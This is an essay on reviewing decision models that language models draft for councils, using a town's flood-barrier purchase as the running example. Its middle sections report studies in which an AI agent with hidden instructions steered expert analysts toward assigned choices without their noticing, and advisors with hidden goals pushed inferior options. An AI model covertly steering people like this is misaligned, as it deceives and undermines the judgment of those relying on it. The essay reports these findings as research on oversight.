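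A council that faces angry residents has the same motive. "The decision model recommends the barrier" is easier to say at a public meeting than "we think the barrier is worth 2 million". But Porter's history also shows why the public might want such rules, since an official who has to follow a published method finds it harder to favour a friend's land. That protection depends on people being able to dispute the inputs, and the Corps's opponents could at least argue about particular benefits. A council that cites the result of a calculation without its four guesses can still deflect criticism, but it doesn't give the public that protection.

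### Fifty analysts and an agent with an opinion

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a language model that runs software on a user's behalf. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and recommend a policy.

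The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service for its members. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and otherwise stop it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), the board never defined "productivity". The analysts had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

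| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | crop yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms | compare levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | enrolled farms | the whole membership |
| Weighting | every farm counts equally | farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | roll the service out | discontinue it |

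For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying anything, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option. Nobody told the analysts about these instructions, and none of them guessed.

Zhang and Coston report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the first four decisions, where coin flips alone would give 50%. For the outcome measure, they chose it 92% of the time. The influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance, with a lean towards one policy raising its share by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. An exploratory analysis used the coin flips behind those choices to predict whether analysts would recommend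 expanding or stopping the service, and was right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that people's own accounts of how much they relied on AI are incomplete. The town would face the same problem if it asked its consultant whether the 0.15 was the consultant's own judgement.

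People also misjudged what influenced them long before language models existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

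### Deference, indifference or persuasion

Both options in each decision were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. An analyst with no preference could reasonably accept the agent's suggestion.

Some results in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) fit this reading. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view at that point.

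Indifference can't explain the rest. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed. Ordinary second thoughts therefore explain little of the 53-point difference. These analysts may have switched because the agent's argument was good, which would be persuasion rather than deference. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people "were persuaded or went along", and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

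The distinction hardly matters for the cooperative, because each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. Even a choice on which an analyst had no preference could therefore decide the answer. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so its persuasion was honest but one-sided.

The study is limited because it used only one task and synthetic data, the agent's instructions made it an advocate, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers also registered their plan after the first 17 people had started. An agent without hidden instructions might push less, but it wouldn't be neutral, since it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

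The study also did not vary how formal the advice looked, since the agent made its case in conversation. It is good evidence that people adopt early choices made by a language model, and a drafted decision model contains dozens of such choices before the council sees it. But the study does not show whether the diagram adds to the language model's influence.

Using an agent may still have improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports serious flaws of method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the group without it had 11 people, so the 55% means six people. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

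### Fluent explanations and bad advice

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People were typically more confident than the answers' accuracy justified. Longer explanations raised their confidence further but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

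This finding applies directly to decision models, because the last step in drafting one is usually a summary for the council. A page on why 0.15 is reasonable for a river like the town's would probably make the number more convincing, even if the language model wrote the page after choosing the number. Fluent writing can also get higher marks than it deserves under a marking scheme, as with the generic rubric that gave most of the mathematical modelling reports good marks despite their faults.

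Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on deliberately bad AI advice. As Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Each decision had one option that was best under the stated constraints and three worse ones. Some advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and some of those also used known influence tactics.

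The two kinds of misleading advisor multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. On the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. So if the council says it found a decision model helpful, that is very weak evidence that the advice was good.

Automation bias is relying too much on an automated aid, which includes missing what the aid misses. Skill does not reliably prevent it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, the six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers. IT之家 reports that in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study, none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

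Expertise helped more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. People who handed more of the work to the agent got further through the test, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and examine the agent's output. Expertise may have helped more here because there were errors to find. The cooperative's analysts were choosing between two sound methods, and checking one for mistakes wouldn't show them that the other would give different advice.

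This suggests that the town should ask the engineer to do more than check for errors. The engineer could approve every line of the calculation and still not notice that raising the embankment was never among the options considered.

### Explaining a Bayesian network to people who don't use them

One response to misplaced trust is to explain the calculation better. Keppens (2026), in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, studies a difficult case, the Bayesian networks that forensic experts use to weigh evidence. These networks produce a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

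In one example, investigators find a trace on the victim of a violent crime, and it matches a suspect. The network has four variables: whether the suspect is the perpetrator, whether the suspect and victim were in contact, whether a trace passed between them, and whether the recovered trace matches. With Keppens's illustrative numbers, the calculation comes to:

- if the suspect is the perpetrator, P(match) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.814
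- if not, P(match) = 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.022

The ratio is about 37, and it multiplies whatever the odds of the suspect's guilt were before. If they were 1 to 1,000, they become 37 to 1,000, and the probability of guilt is less than 4%. A lay reader could easily take the ratio to mean that the odds of guilt are 37 to 1.

The figure of 37 also depends heavily on one input, the 0.02 probability that a trace matches by chance when the suspect left none. That probability accounts for nearly all of the 0.022, and if it were 0.04, the ratio would fall to about 20. A useful explanation to the jury would include both points, neither of which is obvious from the diagram.

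Keppens compares three ways of having GPT-5.4 explain such a likelihood ratio. In the first, the language model gets only the network and has to do the calculation itself. In the second, ordinary software supplies the ratio and the probabilities of the other variables under each hypothesis. The third adds figures for how much support passes along the network's links. Keppens considers language models good at wording explanations but unsuitable for calculating on their own. It also makes sense for the town to have ordinary software do the calculation and a language model explain the result.

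The study examines the explanations through selected cases, which can show whether an explanation is faithful to the network but not whether jurors who read it would weigh the evidence better. The results of Steyvers and colleagues are a reason to test this on readers, because even a clear and faithful explanation of a guessed number may make people more confident in the guess.

### People also distrust algorithms

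People also often make the opposite error and trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had watched an algorithm make some wrong forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not seen it err, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. A council might react this way if the decision model's output was "don't buy" and the river flooded the next spring, although one flood is weak evidence about whether 0.05 was right.

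People can trust the same tool both too little and too much. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who worked with predictions from an AI system called CheXpert. They often overrode its confident predictions, and when it was uncertain, they often accepted its predictions over their own better ones. More trust overall would have helped with the first error and made the second worse, so the aim should be to help people see when the tool is likely to be right.

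A written structure should help with that because it gives critics something specific to challenge. In He and colleagues' user study, editing a formula corrected more errors than giving feedback in words. The town's missing embankment is also easier to notice in a diagram with one rectangle marked "Barrier" than in a confident paragraph about flood defence.

This advantage goes mostly to readers who can use the structure. Someone who doesn't know what an arrow means can't notice that one is missing, and Eriksson's results suggest that formal presentation may impress these readers in particular. The same diagram could therefore make a hydrologist more critical of the model and a councillor less critical.

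### The comparison nobody has made here

None of these experiments gave people the same advice both with and without a decision model written by a language model. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* comes closest. It compared ordinary one-step analyses of documents with analyses that a language model produced through structured steps, such as uncovering assumptions and looking for what was missing. The documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher, and judges from two other developers also preferred them. Four subject experts, who did not know which analysis was which, were split.

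The analyses differed in content as well as form, and four experts are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the result is a reason not to use a language model to judge whether a structured presentation is better, since it may rate structure more highly than the intended readers do.

A direct trial would be fairly simple. Each participant would act as a council member and receive advice to buy the barrier in one of three formats:

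- a short paragraph with the recommendation and the main reason
- prose that also states all four numbers and the calculation
- the same numbers and calculation as an influence diagram with tables

Comparing the first two formats would show what the numbers add. The second and third have identical content, so comparing them would show what the formal presentation adds.

Every participant would also get a short file of background papers, including the manufacturer's records. For half the participants, the records would show that the barrier holds in 80% of severe floods, so the advice to buy it would be sound. For the other half, the records would show that it holds in 80% of all floods but only 50% of severe ones, so buying it would be the worse option. The advice would be the same in both cases, so a careful reader could find the fault only by comparing the advice with the file.

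The main result would be how many people vote to buy in each case. These figures are invented to show how the trial could distinguish the two theories:

| Format and theory | Vote to buy, sound advice | Vote to buy, faulty advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the numbers | 70% | 50% |
| Diagram, if it only adds authority | 80% | 60% |
| Diagram, if it helps critics | 70% | 30% |

The trial would miss this difference if it asked only how much people trusted the advice, or if it tested only sound advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, it would need about 385 people for each combination of format and file, or about 2,300 in all. It should record each participant's training, since Eriksson's results suggest that the diagram could help some readers and mislead others. It should also ask participants which assumption they would check first, because a person can vote the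 right way for a bad reason.

### What to put on the council's page

Until someone runs such a trial, the town has to choose a presentation based on indirect evidence, which is strongest for ranges. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range around an estimate reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The town can therefore print "0.10 to 0.20" with little fear that readers will dismiss the whole analysis. However, the experiments mostly used official statistics, and a range guessed by a language model deserves less trust.

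Given the finding that people read precision as confidence, the town should round its figures, but only when it prints them. If the software rounded the two expected costs to whole millions, both would become 3m, hiding the difference between the options. Printed figures still need a range, because rounding doesn't show how uncertain they are.

The page should also mark which numbers are guesses. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the language model's internal confidence, people got better at judging which answers were right. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers tell which numbers to trust, because it applies equally to the barrier's quoted price and to the guess for p. But in several of the tests of elicited probabilities, a language model's confidence was an unreliable guide to its accuracy, so it is safer to label each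 number by its source, such as "written quote", "40 river records" or "language model's guess, no source". The label should sit beside the number, since a warning at the end can get lost when someone copies the figure into another document.

Putting the reversal point first has less evidence behind it. The reasoning is that whatever people see first tends to shape what follows, as the asking prices did for the estate agents. If the first thing on the page is "Buy", the council starts from there. Before the town had found its 40 records, the page could have opened like this instead:

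> The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a severe flood in the next ten years is above about 12.5%. We have no river records yet, only a language model's guess of 15%. If the true figure is between 10% and 20%, buying could leave the town anywhere from 0.4m worse off to 1.2m better off. This assumes the barrier holds in 80% of severe floods, which nobody has checked.

A council member can disagree with this without understanding the diagram, because they only need to judge the river, not the calculation. However, "1 in 8" could anchor people's estimates of p.

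To guard against that, members could write down their own estimate of p before they see the page. KIberblick similarly advises people who work with agents to note their own leaning before they write the prompt, then ask for the best argument against the agent's recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or present the best case for each option. None of this guarantees independence, since the analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. But a written estimate would at least show the council how far its members had moved, while most of the analysts' own accounts did not show how far they had.

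## Assigning review and responsibility

Ranges and labels help a council only if someone has checked the numbers behind them, and checking takes far longer than drafting. Squiggle AI usually returns a program within three minutes, while a hydrologist might need a day to decide whether 40 river records are comparable. Suppose a regional agency's staff generate 200 decision models a month and a full review takes 16 hours. Reviewing them all would take 3,200 hours a month, which would require more than 20 full-time reviewers. An agency with two reviewers would have to choose which models to review fully.

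### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The choice should depend on the decision, not on how complicated the decision model looks. The town's two lines of arithmetic could commit it to spending 2 million. Three tiers are probably enough:

| Tier | Decision | Review before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Cheap and easy to undo, such as the order in which to service pumps | The owner reads the assumption list, and software runs the standard tests |
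| Middle | Either expensive or hard to undo | An independent person challenges the options, the sources and any number close to its threshold |
| High | Both expensive and hard to undo, or a possible threat to lives or rights | Subject experts and a modeller challenge everything, the agency rebuilds the decision model several times, and a named official signs |

If 10 of the 200 decision models are in the high tier and take 16 hours each to review, and 40 are in the middle tier and take two hours each, reviewing those 50 takes 240 hours. Two reviewers with 300 hours between them could spend the remaining 60 on two-hour checks of 30 low-tier models, picked at random. If 15 of the 150 models in that tier have a serious fault, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one faulty model.

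The reviewers still have to notice the fault. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to checking analysis, describes training sessions at the energy department in which staff examine a sabotaged model. The agency could add a few sabotaged models to the monthly sample and count how many its reviewers catch.

People may put a decision model in too low a tier, by accident or to avoid waiting for review. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, has seen this in practice. Slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) give the example of a policy that rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists them as low.

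Small risks can also add up. If 150 low-tier decision models take their flood probabilities from the same prompt, one flaw in that prompt affects all of them. The agency should therefore assign the prompt a tier based on the total value of the decisions that rely on it.

When the high-tier queue is full, the decision should wait, or the council should make it without the decision model. Moving the decision to a lower tier to save time would defeat the purpose of having tiers.

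### From draft to expiry date

*The AQuA Book* divides the work between four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. Each role needs one accountable individual, so a language model cannot fill any of them. The officer who prompts the model is the analyst and is responsible for the draft.

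With those roles in place, the procedure has eight steps:

1. *Classify* the decision before anyone drafts a decision model, so that nobody chooses the tier after seeing the advice.
2. *Name an owner*, who answers for the decision model until it expires.
3. *Require the assumption list*, with a source or "no source" beside each entry. Reviewers should send back any draft that arrives without one.
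4. *Challenge it.* The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what a challenger needs: expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. An engineer whose only power is to add a comment lacks the third.
5. *Sign off.* The approver writes down which decision the analysis may support and any conditions on its use.
6. *Log it.* In *The AQuA Book*, a log of assumptions gives each one's effect and reliability, when and why someone made it, who that was and who signed it off. For generated work, NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) add the prompts and any data sources that the builders considered and then dropped. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England.)
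7. *Set expiry dates*, which *The AQuA Book* calls sunset dates, for the data as well as for the whole decision model.
8. *Recheck after changes* to the language model, the prompt or the documents it reads.

The last step applies mainly to pipelines. A saved decision model stays the same when a provider updates its language model, but the same prompt may then produce a different decision model. To check for differences, the agency can keep a fixed set of briefs, including some whose earlier drafts had known faults, and run them through the old and new versions. It should also ask the provider for a fixed version, because the language model can change while the product name stays the same.

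Ten minor edits to a prompt can alter the results as much as one major edit, even if none of them would trigger a recheck on its own. The PRA recommends tracking minor changes cumulatively. It also warns that monitoring every six months may be too slow for AI models that recalibrate themselves.

### The file on the flood barrier

For the town, the record could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
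| Tier | High, because the barrier costs 2m, the town cannot return it and a flood could kill people |
| Owner | The director of works |
| Analyst | The officer who wrote the brief and prompted the language model |
| Assurers | A hydrologist and an engineer from another county, with no ties to the manufacturer |
| Findings | The draft omits the embankment; the 0.8 covers all floods, not just severe ones; 40 records put p at 0.05 |
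| Advice signed off | Neither buy the barrier nor raise the embankment for now |
| Expiry | Two years, or earlier if the river rises above five metres or someone builds upstream |

With p at 0.05, doing nothing costs 1.0m on average, raising the embankment costs 1.5m and buying the barrier costs 2.2m. Even a barrier that never failed would cost 2m, so the assurers can leave the dispute over the 0.8 unresolved. They do need to find out whether the town could survive a 20m loss, because comparing average costs assumes that it could. The finance director should answer that in writing, and if the answer is no, the council would have to go back and look at insurance.

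The early expiry conditions determine when the town reviews its decision, but the review may not change it. Suppose the river tops five metres next spring. Adding that decade to the records, with the language model's guess still weighted as ten, raises p to 3.5/51, or about 0.07, but the embankment is worth its price only if p is above 0.10. It would take four severe floods in the next ten comparable records to push the estimate that high. Next spring's flood would, however, let the town replace the guessed damage figure of 20m with a real one.

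### What existing rules require

No rule requires the town to do most of this. The closest rules apply to banks, central government, medicines and certain uses of AI, and they differ in whether they cover a decision model that a language model wrote.

From 2011, US bank supervisors relied on a letter, SR 11-7, about the losses that faulty or misused quantitative models can cause. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

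The guidance does not mention statistical programs written by a language model. On the most natural reading, it covers the program even though the language model is out of scope, because the principles still apply to traditional statistical models and make no exception based on who wrote the code. They also apply to parameter values that a bank gets from a vendor, and a bank could sensibly treat a language model's probabilities the same way. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information that would cover banks' use of generative AI.

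The UK rules have a wider technical scope but apply to fewer firms. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, covers every type of model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whether the bank or a vendor built it, so it would cover a generated decision model. The bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework and have models validated independently. But the statement applies only to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026, and under its *LIAF01/26* (2026) these firms also assess their stress-test models against it.

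*The AQuA Book* has the broadest reach, covering all analysis for UK central government, from spreadsheets to AI systems. A town council can adopt it voluntarily. It treats most AI as a "black box", whose workings are hard to inspect, and so puts more weight on having experts validate the outputs. The language model fits that description, but a reviewer can read the decision model it writes line by line. A department that generates a decision model should therefore scrutinise it at least as closely as a human analyst's spreadsheet. The guide also recommends more checking for novel methods and for analysis that affects the public.

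Companies that submit evidence to NICE must declare any use of AI, explain why they chose it and report what people contributed. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, last reviewed in August 2024, holds the company accountable for everything it submits. AI may support people's work but not replace it. NICE's *How this position statement was developed* describes, but does not endorse, a possible use in which people choose the decision model's structure and parameters before a language model writes the code.

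A working group at ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, wrote reporting guidelines for research that uses language models. *The ELEVATE-AI LLMs Framework* (2025) sets out ten areas to report on, including accuracy, reproducibility and fairness, and tests them on a cost-effectiveness model built by GPT-4. It rates the available methods for checking calibration as immature, a serious gap for anyone relying on guessed probabilities. Its checklist score reflects how fully a study reports its methods, so a well-documented bad guess can score highly. The published version, *ELEVATE-GenAI*, is also a set of reporting guidelines, so a reviewer can use it to see what is missing from a file but should not assume that a complete file means the model is sound.

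The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring human oversight, but those requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

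The list in Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. It does not include buying a flood barrier, so a European town in the same position would probably have no oversight duty under these articles. A generated decision model that ranked people for housing support might be covered, but the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. The Act also defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and a fixed formula in a saved spreadsheet may not meet that definition even if a language model wrote it.

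### Who framed the question, and who gains

A decision model can satisfy all these rules and still answer a question that suits one party. Sensitivity auditing is a way to look for this. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues set out its seven rules in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), whose title refers to the use of Latin to intimidate people who don't understand it. Where a sensitivity analysis varies the inputs, a sensitivity audit also examines the people and purposes behind them. In short, the rules tell an auditor to:

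1. check whether someone is using mathematics to impress rather than to inform
2. hunt for unstated assumptions
3. check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to get a result
4. find the sensitive assumptions before critics do
5. make the analysis open to outsiders
6. ask whether the analysts did the right sums, as well as whether they did the sums right
7. vary the uncertain inputs together, not one at a time

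The auditor of the barrier model would start with the brief. If the officer wrote "Should we buy this flood barrier?" after a visit from the manufacturer, that would explain why the embankment is missing. The manufacturer and riverside homeowners gain from a purchase, while taxpayers on the hill help pay for it and people downstream may get the diverted water. Any of them may have reason to skew a number. Opponents of the barrier could also exaggerate the doubt about p to delay a decision, which the third rule is meant to catch.

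The sixth rule raises a harder issue, because the calculation measures damage in money. Flooding ten houses worth 1m each counts the same as flooding 50 houses worth 200,000 each. A town that used this measure to decide which streets to protect would favour the expensive ones. No range for p would reveal this, because the fault is in how the decision model measures damage.

This kind of audit is especially useful for generated decision models because a language model tends to accept the framing it is given. NICE warns that language models may match their answers to what the user seems to believe. The fact that someone benefits from a number is not evidence that it is wrong, and the manufacturer's 0.8 could be accurate. But the town can use the finding to decide where to look for independent data. Auditors should also disclose their own interests.

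### Review by a second language model

A second language model could read all 200 drafts in the time a person takes to read one. An experiment in NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) suggests that a language model can judge test results well. NICE had a spreadsheet that compared two ways of managing asthma, and an economist had already tested it against a 14-item checklist. Software repeated the tests by changing the inputs, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the outputs had changed as they should.

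The language model agreed with the economist on 12 of the 14 items. One of the other two did not apply to this spreadsheet. The other was a test that sets the value of health to zero, which the economist had recorded as a pass and the language model correctly recorded as a failure. Someone had forgotten to reset the values that vary with age and sex, and the test passed after a correction. This is a good result for a routine check that people find tedious, though it comes from a single spreadsheet.

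Another of the report's experiments shows that such a checklist would miss differences in assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, each rebuilt a published decision model about medicines that cause dependence. Total costs differed from the published ones by 23%, and health outcomes by 37%. A line-by-line check found only three errors in 1,500 lines of code. The company that ran the experiment attributed most of the gap to different assumptions, which would not be flagged by testing whether the outputs respond correctly to the inputs. The conclusions about cost-effectiveness stayed the same, but NICE notes that gaps of this size could matter in other cases.

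Shared errors are the main limit on this kind of review. Suppose 20% of drafts have a serious fault and a reviewing language model catches 80% of faults. If its mistakes were independent of the drafting model's, only 4% of drafts would still be faulty after review, and a second such reviewer would reduce that to 0.8%. Now suppose half of the faults come from misconceptions the language models share, and a reviewer catches only 10% of those. The first review would leave 11% of drafts faulty and the second 8.5%. Adding reviewers does little once most of the remaining faults are shared.

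These rates are invented, but language models tend to share mistakes. The agency can improve the chance of catching them by using another company's language model, giving it documents that the first one lacked, and asking narrow questions such as "Which floods does the 0.8 cover?" The agency should send back any draft that fails the check, and people should still review high-tier decision models that pass.

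### Auditing an explicit world model

A more ambitious proposal would have people check the description of the world once and leave software to check every plan against it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
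- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system's behaviour meets the specification if the world model is right

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its Safeguarded AI programme around this idea. In the programme's original plan, AI helps experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both.

For the town, the world model would contain the river, the barrier and the damage. The specification might require the chance of losing 20m within ten years to stay below 5%. With p = 0.15 and e = 0.8, buying the barrier leaves a 3% chance, and a verifier could prove that this meets the limit. Nobody would need to trust the AI system that suggested buying. This would also help reviewers handle large numbers of drafts, since one careful audit could serve hundreds of plans.

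But the proof can't correct errors in what the people audited. If the barrier holds in only half of severe floods, the chance of the loss is 7.5% and the plan breaks the limit. Experts could at least find that error by testing barriers. The specification is harder to check because they can compare it only with what people want, and people may not have thought of everything. This one omits the village downstream, so a plan that sends the water there would pass with a valid proof.

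Supporters can reasonably reply that a written specification is easier to criticise than an unwritten one, and that a cautious verifier can require a plan to be safe across a range of world models. But caution can leave the town without an acceptable plan. If p could be as high as 0.25 and e as low as 0.5, the chance of the loss with the barrier could reach 12.5%, and the verifier would rightly reject the barrier. The approach looks more promising for machines and electricity grids, where engineers can measure how the system behaves and largely agree on what counts as a failure. In the town, people would still disagree about the river and the village, but over a more formal document.

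### When nobody chose the number

Suppose the town had bought the barrier based on the original draft, and a resident later asked who decided that p was 0.15. The officer only typed the question, the director assumed that the officer had checked the answer, and the council relied on the director. The language model produced the number but cannot be held responsible for it. *The AQuA Book*'s log of assumptions has a space for the name of whoever made each one, and the town would have no name to enter for this one.

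The simplest solution is to treat anyone who adopts a number as having chosen it. The log entry would be "Language model's guess, adopted by the director of works on 3 March", and the director would have to defend the number or replace it. Decision analysts have long treated experts' answers this way. It also matches NICE's principle that using AI does not transfer accountability to the company that made the tool. By the same principle, an agency that checks submissions with AI is still accountable for its verdict.

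Adoption means little if the owner has no real chance to refuse. A director who signs 40 decision models in an afternoon takes the blame for them without reviewing them, and much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set the workload. *The AQuA Book* makes senior leaders responsible for giving staff enough time, and calls for any shortfall to be stated openly in the record. The problem is likely to grow. The Bank of England (2026) reports that participants at its meetings with firms questioned whether keeping a "human in the loop" can still work as AI agents take on more, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the systems may do.

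A signature is also weak evidence of independent judgement, because experienced analysts readily adopted an agent's choices as their own. If the owner writes down a reason for accepting each important number, others can at least dispute those reasons.

Later reviewers should judge the owner on what the file contained at the time, not on whether a flood came. After England's Department for Education made an error in its 2024–25 school funding allocations, it investigated why its checks had missed the mistake and also published an independent review. Asking why the checks failed is more useful to the next council than blaming one person.

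### When to use no decision model

Some decisions don't need a decision model or the review that goes with it. NICE wants AI methods used only where they have demonstrable value, and prefers a more explainable method where one would suffice. For a cheap and reversible choice, such as whether to open the sandbag store on Saturdays, the town will learn more from a month's trial than from a diagram. In other cases, one comparison is enough. If the manufacturer's quote had been 25m, more than the damage the barrier could prevent, the value of p would not have mattered.

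A decision model is also a poor choice when the most important input is unknown but easy to get. If a hydrologist can supply the river records in a week and the purchase can wait, the town should get the records first. A generated draft that fills in a plausible value of 0.15 for the missing input could make the wait seem unnecessary.

Residents may also disagree about questions that aren't quantitative, such as whether to move a graveyard to make room for the embankment, or whether the town may protect itself by flooding its neighbours. A language model will put a monetary value on either if asked, but the council should debate these questions directly, and the law may already settle the second. If the council has already made up its mind, a decision model can only make the decision look better justified, and publishing the actual reasons would be more honest.

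A high-stakes decision model that nobody qualified has time to review is usually worse than no model, because people may treat its numbers as checked. If the council decides without a model, it should write down the options it considered, its reasons, what it does not know and the date when it will revisit the decision.
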